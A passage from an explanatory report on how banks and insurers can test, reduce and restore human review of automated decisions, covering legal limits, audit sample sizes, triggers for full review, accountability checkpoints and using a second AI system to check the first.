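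Neither method measures everything a checkpoint does. Staff may prepare cases more carefully because they know a colleague might read them. If they don't know which cases will skip review, they will prepare the unreviewed half just as carefully, so the test will miss this benefit.

### When skipping review is unlawful or unfair

A bank or insurer can't use this test where the law requires a person to review the decision. Under Arizona's rule on medical refusals, for example, no refusal can skip review. In the EU, a serious decision made without a reviewer can fall under the GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions. Customers in the test must also keep any right to ask for a review afterwards.

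Even where it is lawful, the test can be unfair if a mistake harms the customer. A customer loses little if a £40 payment goes through without review and the bank refunds any fraud. But if the machine freezes her wages, she could miss her rent, and the bank's better statistics will not help her. The test should therefore mostly use decisions in the customer's favour, small amounts, and cases where the bank can reverse and pay for mistakes. It should leave out customers the bank knows to be vulnerable.

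For the other cases, the bank can instead have people review everything and investigate their overrides. It can randomly give some cases a quick review and others a thorough one, as long as the quick review meets legal requirements. Or it can add review at random to cases that currently have none, which takes protection away from nobody. The bank could also compare busy days, when some cases go unreviewed, with quiet ones. This is easier still, but fraud may be different on busy days.

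### When to check fewer cases

A bank can reasonably stop reviewing every case when the largest likely benefit of review is worth less than its cost. It should apply this rule separately to each main type of case and customer, because reviewers who add nothing on card payments may still protect older customers making large transfers.

Before it relaxes review, the bank has to know why reviewers find so few errors. If they found 12 last month and catch about 40% of seeded errors, the machine probably made about 30. If 30 errors in 10,000 cases are acceptable, the bank can review fewer cases. But if reviewers catch only 4% of seeded errors, the machine made about 300, and the bank should improve the review or the machine.

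The sample that people still review must be large enough, and reviewed carefully enough, to show when the machine gets worse. Suppose the bank reviews a random 500 of 10,000 cases each month and the machine's error rate doubles from 3% to 6%. Reviewers who catch 40% of errors would find about 12 a month instead of 6. If the alarm is set at 12 errors, so that it rarely goes off by chance at the old error rate, the bank has only about a 54% chance of noticing the change in any one month. Careful auditors who catch nearly every error would find about 30 instead of 15, and an equally strict alarm would give the bank an almost 90% chance of noticing. At 20 minutes each, 500 careful reviews take 167 hours, compared with 833 hours to review all 10,000 cases at five minutes each.

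Smaller samples may also be better for the reviewers. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI that graded student tests. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. The study consisted of only four workshops and did not measure whether people caught more errors that way.

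It seems wise to reduce review in steps, perhaps from all cases to half, then to 20% and 5%, with a gate at each step. The random sample should never fall to zero, and a person should still review every case with a special trigger, such as a very large payment.

### When to restore full review

A bank should need less evidence to restore review than to relax it, because a false alarm wastes some staff time while a missed problem can harm thousands of customers. In its draft, the Financial Stability Board suggested defining in advance what would move a system from one form of oversight to another. The conditions below are illustrative.

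| What happens | What the bank does | When it can relax again |
|---|---|---|
| The model, its instructions, its tools or the supplier's version changes | Reviews all affected cases | After 300 careful audits without a serious error |
| Errors in the sample reach the alarm level | Audits a second sample at once, and restores full review if the result is similar | After two months within the limit |
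| A new product or customer group appears | Reviews all cases in that group | When the group has passed its own gate |
| The system seriously harms a customer | Stops automatic action on similar cases and checks past ones | When staff have found and fixed the cause |

A bank that needs an error limit below about 1% will need more than 300 audits.

A bank also needs enough reviewers to restore full review. If it has cut review from 833 hours a month to 167, it can't go back immediately, and its former reviewers may be out of practice. It needs trained staff it can move from other work, or a plan to send fewer cases through the system until it has enough reviewers. Otherwise the same few analysts will have to review every case, with only a minute for each.

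### Keeping a checkpoint that rarely changes anything

Some checkpoints are worth keeping even though they prevent few errors. Pan accepts in The Business Times that a checkpoint may remain necessary for audit or accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene. This argument is most convincing when the decision is serious and somebody must be able to explain it. If a bank closes 200 accounts a month and a manager spends half an hour reviewing each closure, she works 100 hours and might reverse only one. The bank could reasonably defend that work, because the other 199 customers can also get an explanation from someone who has read their file.

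Green's objection about blame applies here too, and Gaube and colleagues also warn against making people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. A bank that keeps a checkpoint for accountability should record that as its purpose, give the reviewer enough time and authority to refuse, and not count the checkpoint as protection against errors when assessing the system's risk.

### Using AI to check AI

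A second AI system can check every case at little cost, and boredom doesn't make its checks less reliable. In its draft, the Financial Stability Board accepted that machines may do most of the monitoring in some cases, while firms and individuals remain accountable. The second system could also send doubtful cases to a person instead of overturning decisions itself. If it flags 80% of the first system's 300 errors and 1% of the 9,700 correct decisions, a person has to review 337 cases instead of 10,000.

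This works much less well if both systems make the same errors. If each is wrong on 3% of cases and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on about 9 cases in 10,000. If half of the first system's errors have a cause that also makes the second wrong, that number rises to about 155. Errors can share a cause when both systems read the same forged payslip, learn from the same analysts' past decisions or use the same underlying language model.

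People and machines may make fewer of the same mistakes. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, at least one human first reader missed 15 of 95 cancers, and the AI missed 8, so the AI must have found at least seven of those 15. This supports using AI to check people, or people to check AI, but it doesn't show that a second AI would find what the first one missed.

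A bank can make shared errors less likely by giving the second system different evidence. A checker that reads only the first system's summary of a loan application will probably accept a wrong income, while one that compares the original payslips with payments into the applicant's account may catch the error. Simple rules can also help, because they tend to fail differently from a language model. Buying the second system from another supplier may help less than it seems, because both suppliers may have built on the same model.

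The bank should test the checker on real errors made by the first system, not on invented ones, which may be easier to spot. If human auditors have found 100 real errors and the checker flags only 40 of them, the bank should assume it will catch 40% of errors, whatever the rate in the supplier's own tests. People should also keep auditing a random sample of the cases that both systems approved, because any errors the systems share will be among those cases.
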